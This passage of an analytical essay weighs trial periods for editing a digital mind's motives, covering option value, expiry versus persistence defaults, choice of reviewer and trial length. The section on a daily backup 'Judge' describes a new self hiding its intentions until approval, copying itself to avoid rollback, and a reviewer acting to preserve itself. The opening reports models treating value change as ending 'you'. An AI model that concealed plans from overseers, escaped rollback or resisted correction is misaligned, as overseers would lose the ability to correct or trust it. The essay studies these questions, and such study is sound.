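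For edits to motives, this suggests that how a mind defines itself could matter as much as any general preference for the status quo. The preference-trained models had learned that if their preferences changed, the result would be "a different individual, not you". A mind that believed this would have a reason to refuse the trial before it started. If it accepted the trial anyway and still held this belief on day ninety, it might regard reversion as the end of the individual it had become, and so keep the edit whether the default was to retain it or revert it. A mind that thought of itself as its whole model family might treat the same edit as routine maintenance, since the family would survive a change to one member.

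These were answers to hypothetical questions. Nobody in either study altered a model's values for a trial period and then asked whether it wanted to go back, and a model that rejects a proposal in a multiple-choice question might behave differently when it has tools and a real deadline. A model may also oppose change because it thinks its present values are good, which is not the same as status quo bias. Separating the two would take a comparison like the one Samuelson and Zeckhauser made with their students. Researchers could describe two sets of motives to a model in neutral terms, then label one as the model's current set, then the other, and see whether the label alone changed its choice. They could also keep the label fixed and change only what would happen if the model gave no answer. That would show whether the model favoured its present state or whatever the default was, which is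 the distinction that matters for choosing between expiry and persistence.

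## The option value of an edit that can be undone

Inertia explains how a default can determine whether an edit is kept, but choosing between the two defaults also requires an estimate of the edit's value. A mind trying out an edit doesn't know that value yet. It can decide later, when it knows more, and economists have worked out how to value that option.

### What a later decision is worth

The idea comes from environmental economics. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers land that can be either preserved or developed. An owner who preserves it this year can still develop it next year, when she will know more about what each use is worth, but she can't undo development. Preservation therefore has an extra value that isn't counted when average returns are compared. Arrow and Fisher called this quasi-option value, which later writers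 often shorten to option value.

Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result while studying a plan to run a ring road around Paris through public forests. Planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple derivation that also works for an edit. Let K be the value of living with the edit from now on and R the value of returning to the old motives. A mind that must decide at once can only choose the option with the higher average, which is worth max(E[K], E[R]), where E stands for an average over everything that might turn out to be true. A mind that learns the truth first will choose the better option in each case, which is worth E[max(K, R)]. Option value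 is the difference:

E[max(K, R)] − max(E[K], E[R])

The difference is never negative, because a mind can always ignore what it has learned and choose as it would have before. It is zero if the mind learns nothing that could change its choice.

Suppose the translator sees a 70 per cent chance that wanting less recognition will suit her, making each month with the edit worth 2 units more to her than a month without it. She sees a 30 per cent chance that it will turn out badly, making each month worth 3 units less. She expects to live with the result for 100 months. Adopting the edit for good is worth 0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 300, or 50 units on average. If she could find out first, she would keep the edit only in the good case, which is worth 0.7 × 200, or 140 units on average. The option value is the difference, 90 units. If a bad month were 6 units worse instead of 3, adopting the edit for good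 would be worth −40 and she would refuse it. Finding out first would still be worth 140, and all of that would be option value, because refusing the edit is worth 0.

Irreversible actions can still be right. Arrow and Fisher held that irreversibility lowers the benefits of an action, which the decision-maker then weighs against the costs as usual. A trial can also lose more than its information is worth. If a trial of the milder edit lost the translator more than 90 units, she would do better to adopt the edit outright.

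### Learning by trying

Arrow and Fisher's landowner learns by waiting, but the translator could leave her motives alone for ten years and still not know what it is like to care less about praise. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call learning independent when information arrives whatever the owner does with the land, and dependent when only development produces it. Their example of dependent learning is oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough to sell. In such cases uncertainty becomes a reason to act, at least on a small scale. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, makes a similar point about releasing genetically modified organisms. The usual argument for holding back can fail if only an irreversible commitment brings new information.

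If the edit were irreversible, the translator could learn from it only by committing to it. Because she can undo it, she can learn without committing, so option value gives her a reason to try the edit, whereas it gave the landowner a reason to wait.

How strong that reason is depends on whether she could learn the same things without the edit. Fisher and Hanemann thought that people deciding about land usually could, since biologists can study a forest that nobody has cut down. The translator could question other emulations who have had the edit, although their answers would be about their lives and not hers. It also matters how much she has to change to learn. If the company can learn as much from a few wells as from a hundred, it should drill a few. Likewise, if reducing her desire by a tenth would teach her as much as reducing it by two-thirds, the smaller edit is the better trial, though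 a tenth might be too little to notice.

### Keeping options open for unknown tastes

The translator may also be unsure what she will want on day ninety. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a set of options now and pick one option from it later. Someone with a preference for flexibility considers a set at least as good as any of its subsets, and may strictly prefer a set with both "keep" and "revert" to a set with only one of them. If she already knew which one she would want, the other would add nothing.

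Kreps proved that, under certain conditions, such a person chooses as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. Her value for a set A has the form

V(A) = Σₛ maxₓ∈A U(x, s)

where s runs over the tastes she might have and U(x, s) is the value of option x if she turns out to have taste s. For each possible taste she counts the best option in the set, and then she adds up the results. If she would keep the edit with calmer tastes and revert it with more ambitious ones, only the set with both options serves her in either case.

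The formula treats every future taste as worth satisfying, but a mind about to edit its motives may disagree. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, extended Kreps's analysis to people who sometimes prefer to restrict their own future choices. The translator might know that she would revert the edit out of envy if a rival won another prize, and might want to be unable to revert it for a week. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (2026) models a different motive for commitment, in which people judge their choices against what they would have chosen with perfect hindsight. A mind like that might give up the right to revert so that it doesn't keep wondering whether it should have reverted.

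### The argument for trials and its premises

With these ideas, the argument for trying an edit goes as follows:

1. The mind doesn't know whether the edit would be good for it.
2. Living with the edit for a while would help it find out.
3. Undoing the edit is cheap and complete.
4. The reviewer can use what the trial taught.
5. So a trial can be worth more than either refusing the edit or adopting it for good.

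It is reasonable to assume that a mind would be uncertain about a new motive. It would be less uncertain if it remembered having the same edit before, or if a thousand near-identical copies had all tried the edit and reported back. Even a mind with doubts gains nothing from a trial if no likely result would change its decision.

The closest human evidence that a trial can be informative comes from deep brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that send current into part of the brain. *No going back?* (Pugh, 2019) discusses a patient with Parkinson's disease whose stimulator restored much of his movement but made him manic and unfit to make decisions. With the current off, he could think clearly but was severely disabled. In that state he had to choose between a nursing home without stimulation and a psychiatric ward with it, and he chose to keep the stimulation.

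Pugh connects the case to what the philosopher Laurie Paul calls a transformative experience, one that is radically new to a person and fundamentally changes her. Nobody can know in advance what such an experience will be like, so it is hard to give informed consent to it. A reversible treatment, unlike an operation that destroys brain tissue, lets the patient find out before committing. A motivational edit could be transformative in the same sense, in which case no description of it would fully replace a trial.

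Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six language models tools to rewrite their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. A model drafted a new prompt, tried it in test conversations, and then either committed the change or declared that it had finished. Two Claude models from Anthropic declared themselves finished in every run, while OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in 11 per cent. One GPT-4o run, which Stroganov extended by hand, kept elaborating its prompt for 101 rounds. A system prompt is not a motivation, but the result suggests that two minds could run similar trials and disagree about whether they had learned enough.

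Stroganov also devised a way to check whether a model's changes were real improvements. The model compared two answers to the same question, one from the old prompt and one from the new, without being told which was which. It then compared them in the opposite order, and its verdict counted only if it was the same both times. The translator could try something similar with unlabelled diary entries from before and during her trial, though she might recognise too many of them.

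The most doubtful premise is that an edit can be completely undone. Pugh accepts that deep brain stimulation is only partly reversible, despite its reputation. Inserting the electrodes can damage tissue. Some patients treated for movement disorders for more than four and a half years kept part of the benefit after the current stopped, although an earlier study found no such persistence after six months. *Exploratory study of the long-term footprint of deep brain stimulation* examined animals a month after stimulation ended and found that lasting effects depended on the target. Stimulating the lateral hypothalamus, which helps regulate hunger, left lasting changes. Animals with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, showed the same changes whether or not they had received current, presumably because of the electrodes themselves.

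Memories formed under an edit can preserve its effects after the edit is undone, even though software has no tissue to scar. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) changed an AI agent's written self-description from careful to decisive and let the agent store memories while it worked under the new description. Tallam then restored the old description but left the memories in place. The agent scored 2.0 for decisiveness before the edit, 7.0 during it and 5.4 after the reversion, so 68 per cent of the shift remained. Its behaviour also no longer matched the restored description.

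This is close to the reversion the translator plans. But the test was small, with five tasks and another model as judge. In a follow-up with two other models, behaviour also stayed far from its starting point after the description was restored, but almost any change to the models' input might have had that effect. The follow-up never restored the old description and removed the memories together, so Tallam could not show that memory was responsible.

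The last premise requires a reviewer who remembers the trial, is competent to judge it and has a standard to judge it by. Reversion preserves the memories, and Parkinson's patients can recover their competence when stimulation stops. Providing a standard is harder. Koch points out that an agent may choose an experience while knowing that the experience will change its preferences in ways it can't easily predict. If an edit changes what the reviewer counts as an improvement, the verdict may depend on which version of the mind reviews it.

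### Why the argument does not choose a default

The five steps don't depend on what happens if the reviewer does nothing. Under either default, the translator can keep or end the edit on day ninety, so both preserve the option that gives the trial its value. The argument supports making edits reversible and giving minds a real chance to review them.

Pugh separates a change that is temporary from one whose timing a person can control. A cold is temporary, but nobody decides when it ends. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, an online essay, similarly distinguishes effects that fade when people stop sustaining them from effects that people can reverse by trying. An edit that lapsed on day ninety and allowed no renewal might sound more reversible than one that stayed, but the translator couldn't control when it ended. She could control an edit that stayed until she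 dismissed it, provided the means of reverting it worked. The option to decide consists in that control, which she can have whether an edit lapses unless renewed or stays unless dismissed.

### A worked comparison of the defaults

The defaults differ in value once the reviewer might fail to act. The following model illustrates this with invented numbers. An edit is good with probability p and otherwise bad. A good edit brings a gain of b a month, and a bad one brings a loss of h a month, for N months after the trial. By the end of the trial the reviewer knows whether the edit is good, and she acts on that knowledge with probability a. Otherwise she never acts. The model leaves out the trial months because they are the same under both defaults.

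Under the expiry default, a bad edit always ends. A good edit continues only if she reaffirms it, so the design is worth

N·p·a·b

Under the persistence default, a good edit always continues. A bad edit also continues unless she reverts it, so the design is worth

N[p·b − (1 − p)(1 − a)h]

Subtracting the expiry value from the persistence value gives

N(1 − a)[p·b − (1 − p)h]

This example uses the translator's earlier figures, p = 0.7, b = 2 and N = 100, and sets a to 0.6. The results for the milder and harsher edits follow.

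| | Bad month costs 3 | Bad month costs 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the edit for good, with no undo | 50 | −40 |
| Trial with expiry default | 84 | 84 |
| Trial with persistence default | 104 | 68 |
| Trial with a reviewer who always acts | 140 | 140 |

Persistence is better by 20 for the milder edit and worse by 16 for the harsher one. The sign depends only on the expression in square brackets, which is the average monthly value of adopting the edit with no chance to undo it. In this model, persistence is therefore better for an edit worth adopting outright, and expiry is better for one worth trying only because she can undo it. With these figures, expiry becomes better when the loss in a bad month exceeds about 4.7.

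A default takes effect only when the reviewer fails to act. Anything she learned from the trial then goes unused, so the best default is the outcome she would have chosen before the trial began.

The accuracy of the trial doesn't alter this comparison. If the reviewer judges the edit correctly only four times in five, then for the milder edit, expiry falls to about 56 and persistence to about 76, which leaves the same gap of 20. The gap widens as her attentiveness, a, falls, because the default matters more, but the same default is still better.

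As with the newspaper's offers, a persistence default can also deter a mind from starting a trial. With these figures, a trial under persistence has negative value if a bad month loses more than about 11.7 units. Under expiry, the trial is worth 84 units however bad a bad month is, not counting any loss during the trial period itself.

### A new chance every month

A reviewer who misses the deadline may get another chance to act. Suppose she has a chance on day ninety and every month after that, and takes each one with probability a. Her average delay is then (1 − a)/a months. If a is 0.15, which is near the measured rate for inattentive subscribers, this is about 5.7 months.

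That greatly reduces the harm from an unwanted edit, and also the harm from losing a wanted one if she can reinstall it. The table shows the value of each default for the harsher edit, with a = 0.15.

| Chances to act | Expiry | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Once, at the end of the trial | 21 | −13 |
| Every month for reverting, once for reaffirming | 21 | 130 |
| Every month for reverting or reinstalling | 132 | 130 |

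If the translator can only revert the edit and not reinstall it, persistence is a far better default than expiry, even though she would refuse this edit if it were permanent. Under persistence, a bad edit lasts a few extra months, but under expiry, a good edit that lapses is lost for the rest of the hundred months. Expiry would be the better default only if a bad month took away more than about 70 units, 35 times what a good month adds. If she can also reinstall the edit, the earlier rule holds again, but the two defaults differ by only about 2 units, so her choice hardly matters.

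The value of being able to undo an edit depends a good deal on whether the edit can be reinstalled later. *Removing and reimplanting deep brain stimulation therapy devices in resistant OCD*, a report on one patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder, treats the ability to remove a stimulator and implant one again as part of what makes the treatment reversible, but notes that a second operation has its own risks. A digital mind could save the instructions for an edit and run them again without surgery, although they might not fit as well after it had learned more.

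The value of expiry also depends on whether the restored mind wants the edit back. If only half of those who lost a good edit still wanted it once their old motives returned, expiry would be worth about 77 instead of 132.

O'Brien and Folta (2009) argue that a firm can be right to stay in an industry during a bad period, because staying preserves the chance of profits if conditions improve. Similarly, if reinstallation is difficult, a translator who is still undecided on day ninety has some reason to keep the edit a little longer, since she might not be able to get it back once it lapses.

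### What the model leaves out

In the model, the reviewer is equally likely to act whether she wants to keep the edit or end it. Suppose instead that reverting is harder than reaffirming, so that she manages to reaffirm 90 per cent of the time but to revert only 40 per cent of the time. With one chance to act, expiry is then worth 126 for the milder edit and persistence 86, so the ranking reverses. If reaffirming is the harder action and the percentages are swapped, persistence is worth 122 for the harsher edit and expiry 56. A designer who can make one of the actions easier may do more good by doing so than by changing the default. The edit itself could also change how likely the reviewer is to take each action.

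The trial is worth less under both defaults if the edit can't be fully undone. Suppose that 68 per cent of an edit's effect survived every reversion, as in Tallam's small test, and that what remained never faded and did good or harm in proportion to its size. With a = 0.6 and a single review, a trial of the harsher edit would be worth about zero under expiry and −5 under persistence. The translator would then have no reason to start the trial under either default. The case for trying such an edit depends much more on whether reversion works than on which default applies.

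Rare disasters are harder to include because nobody could estimate such small chances from a few dozen trials, yet they can reverse the choice of default. If the milder edit also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000 units a month, and the chance of an ordinary bad result is reduced to match, the average monthly value of adopting it outright falls from 0.5 to about −0.5. Expiry is then better than persistence by 20, whereas persistence was better by 20 before.

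A disastrous edit may also disable the reviewer, leaving her unable to act when it matters most. Expiry helps if the edit lapses without her cooperation and the edited mind can't cancel the lapse. It can't help with damage during the trial or with an edit that destroys the means of reverting it. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) ask how expecting to learn more about a risk later should affect people's efforts to prevent it now. If an edit might be irreversible, any prevention has to come before installation, such as trying a weaker version first or keeping the means of reversion where the edited mind can't reach it.

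## Which version of the mind decides

In the option-value model, the reviewer knows by day ninety whether the edit is good. That assumption is generous, because the edit may have changed the person judging it. The translator could review the edit while she still has it, or a copy of her saved on day 0 could review it. She could also return to her old motives, keep her memories of the ninety days, and then decide. These reviewers may disagree, and no choice of default can establish which of them is right.

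### A judge who wakes every day

In November 1998, members of the Extropians mailing list, an early forum for people who hoped technology would transform the human mind, debated Doug Bailey's plan to keep a backup of the latest acceptable version of his mind, which he called the Judge. Hal Finney's reply, *Re: Mind Survival Strategies* (1998), quotes the plan. Every 24 hours, a gatekeeper AI would start up the backup and let it examine the current mind. If the backup approved, the gatekeeper would save the current mind over it as the next day's Judge. If the backup found the current mind suicidal, psychotic or just weird, the gatekeeper would overwrite the current mind with the backup.

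Rejection is therefore a full rollback, and the mind loses a day of memories. Bailey said what happens if the Judge approves or rejects the edit, but not what happens if the Judge can't decide, so the plan is closer to active choice than to either default.

Finney asked whether Bailey meant 24 hours of subjective time, since a fast mind might live through a century in one ordinary day. He also suggested two ways the Judge could do harm. A mind might become rigid, and its only way out might be a sudden, mind-expanding experience, which the Judge would reject. Or a mind might drift into something like a cult, with each day's Judge slightly more devout than the last, until the Judge helped keep the mind from leaving.

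Finney did not find these cases very convincing. He thought a mind might escape either trap gradually, and a change worth making should still look attractive the next morning. In a later message (1998), he compared the changes that daily review would prevent to religious conversions and very powerful drug experiences. He saw the review as a way for a mind to commit itself to changing gradually.

Drift deserves more weight than Finney gave it. Suppose the translator's desire for recognition fell by one per cent a day and no Judge objected to so small a step. The desire would be at about 40 per cent of its original strength after ninety days and below 3 per cent after a year. She would have gone far beyond the edit she is now testing, and no reviewer would have faced a large decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes love in similar terms. Nobody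 is transformed by smiling at a new acquaintance or by having coffee or dinner, but decades later the two people may have preferences and plans they could not have imagined.

The Judge also has a conflict of interest, because the gatekeeper will overwrite the Judge if it approves the new mind. Finney suspected that a Judge who regarded this as death might reject the new mind, and lose a day's experience, just to preserve its own train of thought. A saved copy of the translator would have the same conflict if it had to stop running once it approved the edit.

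### Ways round the judge

Scott Badger (1998) pointed out that if the new self was pleased with its development and expected a rejection, it might make a secure copy of itself before the Judge ruled. The plan would therefore work only if the older self alone could copy and overwrite. Bailey (1998) agreed, and said that until the Judge approved the new self, it would have only "provisional rights", which would not include the right to set up its own gatekeeper. Bailey did not think that letting rejected selves live on would solve the problem, because each might start its own series of reviews. In a passage that Badger quoted, he predicted that the copies would eventually need more storage than the universe could hold.

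Bailey then noticed that provisional rights could not stop a new self from hiding its intentions from the Judge. The new self might want to make a drastic change, guess that the Judge would refuse, and say nothing. The Judge would see an acceptable mind and approve it. The new self would then be the reference point for the next review and could make the change safely.

Bailey's solution was to have the original self review every later version. If the original rejected version 2, it could start again from version 1 or from itself. This also deals with drift. If the translator's desire fell by one per cent a day and her original self would tolerate a total change of a fifth, it would stop the process on day 23. It would do so even if the change were doing her good. Bailey thought the main danger was that the original might not understand what was valuable about a much later version, and so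 would permanently limit what the mind could become.

The repair also fails if the reviews ever stop. If the translator got final approval on day ninety, the next day she could make the change she had been hiding. A reaffirmation should therefore cover only the edit the reviewer examined, and any further edit should have its own trial.

Michael Lorrey (1998) suggested choosing the new version through a contest rather than by a judge. The original would set a goal and fill a closed world with copies of itself, which could edit themselves and one another within limits. Copies that ranked badly against the goal, or failed to change, would die sooner. Once a copy reached the goal, it could leave, and the original could overwrite itself with that copy. The original would not have to understand each new version, but the copies would still win or lose by a standard it chose before it had learned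 anything from the contest, so a copy that discovered a better goal would have no advantage.

### The edited mind as its own reviewer

The edited mind knows what living with the edit is like, which a saved copy does not. Laurie Paul illustrates the value of that knowledge in an article for Oxford University Press. She imagines a woman whose friends have all become vampires. They love it, would never go back, and say they can't explain it to a human. Paul considers becoming a vampire a transformative experience, so the woman can't make an informed choice beforehand. The translator was in a milder version of the woman's position on day 0.

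The friends' enthusiasm is doubtful evidence. In a book passage reproduced by The Marginalian (2017), Paul points out that they now have vampire preferences, not human ones. Paul (2019) also suggests in *Transformative Experience* that the bite may have twisted their psychology. The translator's friends would have similar reason for caution if she told them on day ninety that she would never go back. She might have discovered that the calmer life is better, or the edit might have made her say so.

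Asking the translator for her reasons might not help. Koch cites experiments in which people gave reasons for choices they had not made. The translator could likewise give sensible reasons for keeping the edit without knowing why she wants to keep it.

How far to trust her judgment depends on what the edit changed. If it only weakened one desire, she can still judge the result by her old standard, such as whether she works better and has stopped resenting her colleague. If it changed the standard itself, her approval shows only that the edit meets the standard it gave her. Her old standard isn't neutral either, a problem Koch calls the evaluative lock, so choosing who reviews such an edit in effect means choosing which standard to apply.

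The philosopher Farbod Akhlaghi, quoted in New Statesman's *Thought experiment 4 becoming a vampire* (2024), asks whether a person's present preferences matter or those of her future self. Richard Pettigrew's answer, in the book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), is that both can matter. Pettigrew treats such a choice much like a group decision, in which the members are one person's past, present and future selves. Each self gets a weight, and the person acts on the weighted average of their values. With just two selves, the value of keeping the edit is

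w × u(new) + (1 − w) × u(old)

where w is the weight of the new self and each u is how much better that self considers keeping the edit than reverting it.

Suppose the translator's old self thinks keeping the edit would be 4 units worse than reverting it, and her new self thinks it would be 6 units better. With equal weights the average is +1, so she keeps the edit, as she would with any weight above 0.4 on her new self. The method counts both selves' preferences, but somebody has to choose the weights and measure those preferences on one scale. An edit could distort that measurement. If it made the new self care ten times as much about keeping it, she would keep it with any weight above one-sixteenth on her new self.

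### The earlier mind as reviewer

An edit can't bias the judgment of a copy saved before the edit was installed. But that copy hasn't lived with the edit either, and the trial was meant to find out what that is like. On day ninety the copy could read the translator's diary, check her work and question her at length. It would still depend on her testimony, as the human in Paul's example depends on the testimony of vampires.

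This matters less when the effects of an edit are easy to see from outside. A saved copy is better at catching obvious damage than at recognising an unfamiliar benefit. It could tell that the translator had become suicidal or had stopped answering her clients, but it would have more trouble judging whether a quieter kind of satisfaction was worth losing the thrill she used to get from praise.

Bailey (1998) suggested, as a partial remedy, that the old mind could receive selected memories from the new one. Bailey was replying to Hanson, who had objected that rejecting a version causes more problems once it has dealt with other people. Bailey added that these memories would carry the new mind's perspective. If the edited translator selected them, she would be choosing the evidence for her own review.

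Bailey also asked whether the old mind should answer for crimes committed by a new mind it had rejected. He thought it should bear some responsibility, though perhaps with a lighter punishment. But if the translator had broken the law during her trial period, her earlier self might reject an edit it would otherwise have kept, in order to get the lighter sentence.

### Old motives with new memories

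If the translator returns to her old motives before deciding, she will remember the trial and judge it by roughly the standard she had when she ordered it. She will also remember any plan to wait for approval and then make a drastic change. Bailey hoped there might be some way for the backup to know the new self's intentions, and the translator would know any she had formed before the review.

The closest human example is a 62-year-old Parkinson's patient described in *Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004). He had received brain electrodes three years earlier, and the stimulation made him manic, with megalomania, chaotic behaviour and serious debts. A mood stabiliser did not help, and no level of stimulation gave him both a clear mind and acceptable movement. He chose a psychiatric ward with stimulation over a nursing home without it.

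After a thorough ethical evaluation, the doctors followed the choice the patient had made with the stimulation off, because they considered him competent in that state. He entered the ward under a legal commitment, as he wished.

Accounts differ on whether the device was fully off. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) describes it as deactivated, but *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie* (Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, 2017) describes a choice between lower and higher levels of stimulation. It reports that as the patient's disease progressed, the gap shrank between a level too low to help his movement and one high enough to disturb his judgement. "Off" may therefore mean only that the stimulation was too weak to make him manic.

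The case shows that someone can leave an altered state, consider it with a clear mind and knowingly choose to go back. Returning the translator to her old motives would therefore not guarantee that she would reject the edit. The case also shows that doctors can choose between two versions of a patient without first deciding which has the better values, since these doctors listened to the version that was competent.

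The patient's choice does not show that he approved of his manic motives. He may have wanted to move and put up with the mania to do so. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that he might have felt more authentic while stimulated, but *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* calls this reading speculative, because it rests on Kraemer's interpretation and not on anything the patient said. He was also choosing between two bad lives. His illness had advanced since the operation, so reducing the stimulation could not return him to his earlier condition. The translator's old life is at least tolerable, so she would lose much less by refusing the edit.

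### When both versions are competent

The translator's friends might have to choose between two competent versions of the same person, which the doctors never had to do. Meier and D'Sa distinguish a treatment's effect on whether a patient can decide from its effect on what a competent patient decides. They illustrate the second with an invented patient, Ruth, who has a stimulator for Parkinson's disease and learns that she has bowel cancer. She understands her options equally well with the device on or off. When it is on, her mood is low and she prefers a simpler operation that would leave the cancer in place. When it is off, she feels able to face a harder operation that might remove the cancer.

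They recommend asking such patients in both states. If the answers agree, nothing more is needed. If they disagree, Meier and D'Sa offer five ways to proceed, all of which could apply to the translator:

- Follow the preference she has in her usual state. After ninety days that would favour her old motives, but after ten years with the edit it would favour the new ones.
- Follow her latest decision, as the law now does for competent patients. The result could then depend on which version somebody asked last.
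- Follow her earliest decision. For patients this would need a new legal mechanism, and it would give them the least time to take in new information.
- Show her the reasons she gave in the other state and ask her again.
- Change the options until both versions choose the same one. Perhaps both would accept a desire for recognition at half its old strength.

Meier and D'Sa do not settle on one method, but they expect the most detailed picture to come from showing the patient the reasons she gave in the other state. A clinician would record her reasons word for word, change the device's state, wait for the effect to settle and ask her to decide again before showing her what she had said. To be fair to both states, the clinician would then have to switch the device back and let her respond to the reasons she gave in the second state. She might still disagree with herself at the end, and she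 has no neutral state from which to settle the matter, because the device is always either influencing her or not.

An outsider could ask which decision fits better with the rest of the patient's life. Meier and D'Sa doubt that most clinicians know their patients well enough to judge this, and patients often can't tell which of their thoughts the stimulation has affected. A relative might know the patient better but would bring other interests into the decision.

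Even after reversion, the translator would not be the same as she was before the trial. Meier and D'Sa note that a patient's memories of one state can influence her decisions in the other, although those memories may feel different when she recalls them. The trial was meant to have some of that influence, but it is hard to distinguish what she learned from the lingering effects of the edit. If reversion removed as little of the edit as it did in Tallam's small test, she would still be judging largely under its influence.

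### Edits that make the reviewer passive or win her over

The option-value model can show when changing the reviewer is worthwhile. For the milder edit, where a bad month subtracts 3 units and the reviewer acts 60 per cent of the time, a trial was worth 84 under expiry and 104 under persistence. Those figures depend on the assumption that the reviewer is as likely to act, and as able to judge, after a bad edit as after a good one.

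Suppose a bad edit makes the translator so passive that she neither reaffirms nor reverts anything. Under expiry, every bad edit lapses and she reaffirms 60 per cent of the good ones, so the trial is still worth 84. Under persistence, every edit stays. The good ones contribute 140 and the bad ones take away 90, which leaves 50, the same as if she had adopted the edit with no way to undo it. Giving her a new chance to revert every month would not help, because she would let each one pass.

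Suppose instead that a bad edit makes her so devoted to it that she always reaffirms it. Good edits don't have this effect, so she still forgets to reaffirm 40 per cent of them. Expiry then keeps 84 units of benefit and all 90 units of harm, for a total of −6, while persistence is again worth 50. Expiry does worse because it removes only good edits. Even if she never missed a deadline, expiry would be worth 50, no better than persistence.

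In the table, the returned mind is the translator with her old motives and her memories of the trial. She acts 60 per cent of the time whether the edit was good or bad, and reversion is complete. In the last row she recognises every bad edit but also turns against half of the good ones, because her old motives keep her from appreciating them.

| Reviewer and kind of bad edit | Expiry | Persistence |
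|---|---|---|
| Edited mind, judgement and attention unaffected | 84 | 104 |
| Edited mind, bad edit makes it passive | 84 | 50 |
| Edited mind, bad edit always wins approval | −6 | 50 |
| Returned mind, judges every edit correctly | 84 | 104 |
| Returned mind, turns against half of the good edits | 42 | 62 |

If the danger is passivity, expiry with the edited mind as reviewer is worth 84 units. Under expiry, a returned mind that judged perfectly would add nothing, and one that undervalued good edits would halve the trial's value. If the danger is an edit that wins its own approval, even a returned mind that undervalues good edits is an improvement under both expiry and persistence. A saved copy that always gave a verdict and rejected every bad edit could wrongly reject up to 64 per cent of the good ones and still beat the 50 units that persistence gives with the edited mind as reviewer.

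The translator may not know whether a bad edit would make her passive or win her approval. If she has to remain the reviewer, expiry is better only when more than about 62 per cent of bad edits would make her passive and the rest would win her approval. An edit that weakens a desire seems more likely to make her passive, and one that installs a conviction or a loyalty seems more likely to win her approval, though nobody has measured either tendency in a digital mind.

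Changing the reviewer also changes what happens if she does nothing. The returned translator has her old motives when the decision is due, so expiry would leave her as she is, while persistence would reinstate the edit. Persistence still scores higher in the table for an edit this promising, but a mind that objects to having its motives changed while it is undecided might reasonably give up those 20 units and choose expiry.

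Expiry can end a bad edit even when nobody is willing to act, as long as it doesn't depend on the edited mind's help. If the edit makes the mind want to defend it, someone outside the edit's influence needs to review it. Even that reviewer can miss slow drift if she compares the mind only with its most recent approved version, so somebody also has to keep the original for comparison and accept that it may not appreciate what the mind has become.

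## How long a trial should last

The translator picked ninety days without much thought. In a reply to Bailey's plan for a daily Judge, Hanson explained why the length of a trial is hard to get right. A day is too short to find out whether you like a new version of yourself. After a week or a month you may know, but by then the new version is hard to reject because it has been dealing with other people, who won't want to undo those dealings. Friends will have changed along with it, and clients will remember conversations that the restored mind has lost. Hanson concluded that review by an old version has a place but is impractical to use often.

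Some of this applies only to a full rollback, which Bailey's plan involved. Under reversion the translator keeps her memories, so she would recognise a client she met on day forty and know what she had agreed to do. But the client hired her for a long anonymous job because she seemed not to mind anonymity, and after reversion she would mind it a lot. Undoing an edit by reversion is less disruptive than a full rollback, but the disruption still grows the longer the trial lasts.

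### Bailey's replies

Hanson imagined two friends who evolve together in a way they both like, until one friend's old self rejects the change and the other's accepts it. Bailey expected this to be uncommon because the old selves were already friends, so each would tend to approve only versions that still got on with the other. But an old self can reject a new one for reasons unrelated to the friendship. If each old self approved 70 per cent of changes and they judged independently, they would disagree 42 per cent of the time. Friends probably judge more alike than that, but they would still disagree often enough for it to be a problem.

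For bad business deals, Bailey suggested "rogue identity insurance". This would cover financial losses, but it wouldn't help a friend who preferred the calmer woman. If the translator reverted halfway through a book and could no longer bear to finish it, the insurer could pay for the publisher to hire someone else. The insurer would have to allow for minds taking more risks during a trial because they are insured, and it would presumably charge more for a longer trial.

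Bailey's idea of giving the old mind selected memories addresses forgetting, which reversion already does more fully. The idea does not help people who relied on motives the mind no longer has.

Bailey's last reply was that the loss is worth accepting for safety. He compared review by an old self to buying government bonds instead of backing an unpredictable startup, and said that any loss is acceptable when the aim is survival. That is a good argument for reviewing an edit that might make a mind suicidal, but the translator's edit probably threatens only her comfort and her work, so the argument is weak in her case. Bailey also thought that lost time matters little to a mind whose only aim is to improve itself. But Hanson's objection was partly about the time of other people, who may have deadlines.

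### The best length in an illustration

A simple model with invented numbers shows how the two pressures combine. Suppose the chance that a bad edit is apparent by month T is 1 − e^(−0.3T), and undoing it then saves 200 − 5T units. The saving falls by 5 units a month to account for what other people have built on the new self. If the translator reviews the edit once, at the end of the trial, the expected saving is the chance that the problem is apparent multiplied by the saving from undoing it.

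| Length of trial | Chance that a bad edit has shown itself | Saving from undoing it | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 26% | 195 | 51 |
| 3 months | 59% | 185 | 110 |
| 8 months | 91% | 160 | 145 |
| 24 months | over 99% | 80 | 80 |

The best length for a trial is just under eight months. A one-month trial misses most bad edits, and a two-year trial catches nearly all of them, but too late to do much good. The translator's ninety-day trial would be too short.

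To see what moves the peak, write λ for the speed at which faults appear (0.3 here), S for the initial saving (200) and c for the monthly loss (5). The best length T then satisfies

e^(λT) = 1 + λ(S/c − T)

If faults appear quickly (λ = 1), the best length falls to about three and a half months. If they appear slowly (λ = 0.1), it rises to thirteen months, and even the best trial saves only 98 units. If other people's losses grow twice as fast, the best length is about five and a half months. Doubling both S and c doesn't change the best length, because it depends only on their ratio. So a subtle edit needs a longer trial than an obvious one, and a mind with few ties can have a longer trial than one with a hundred clients.

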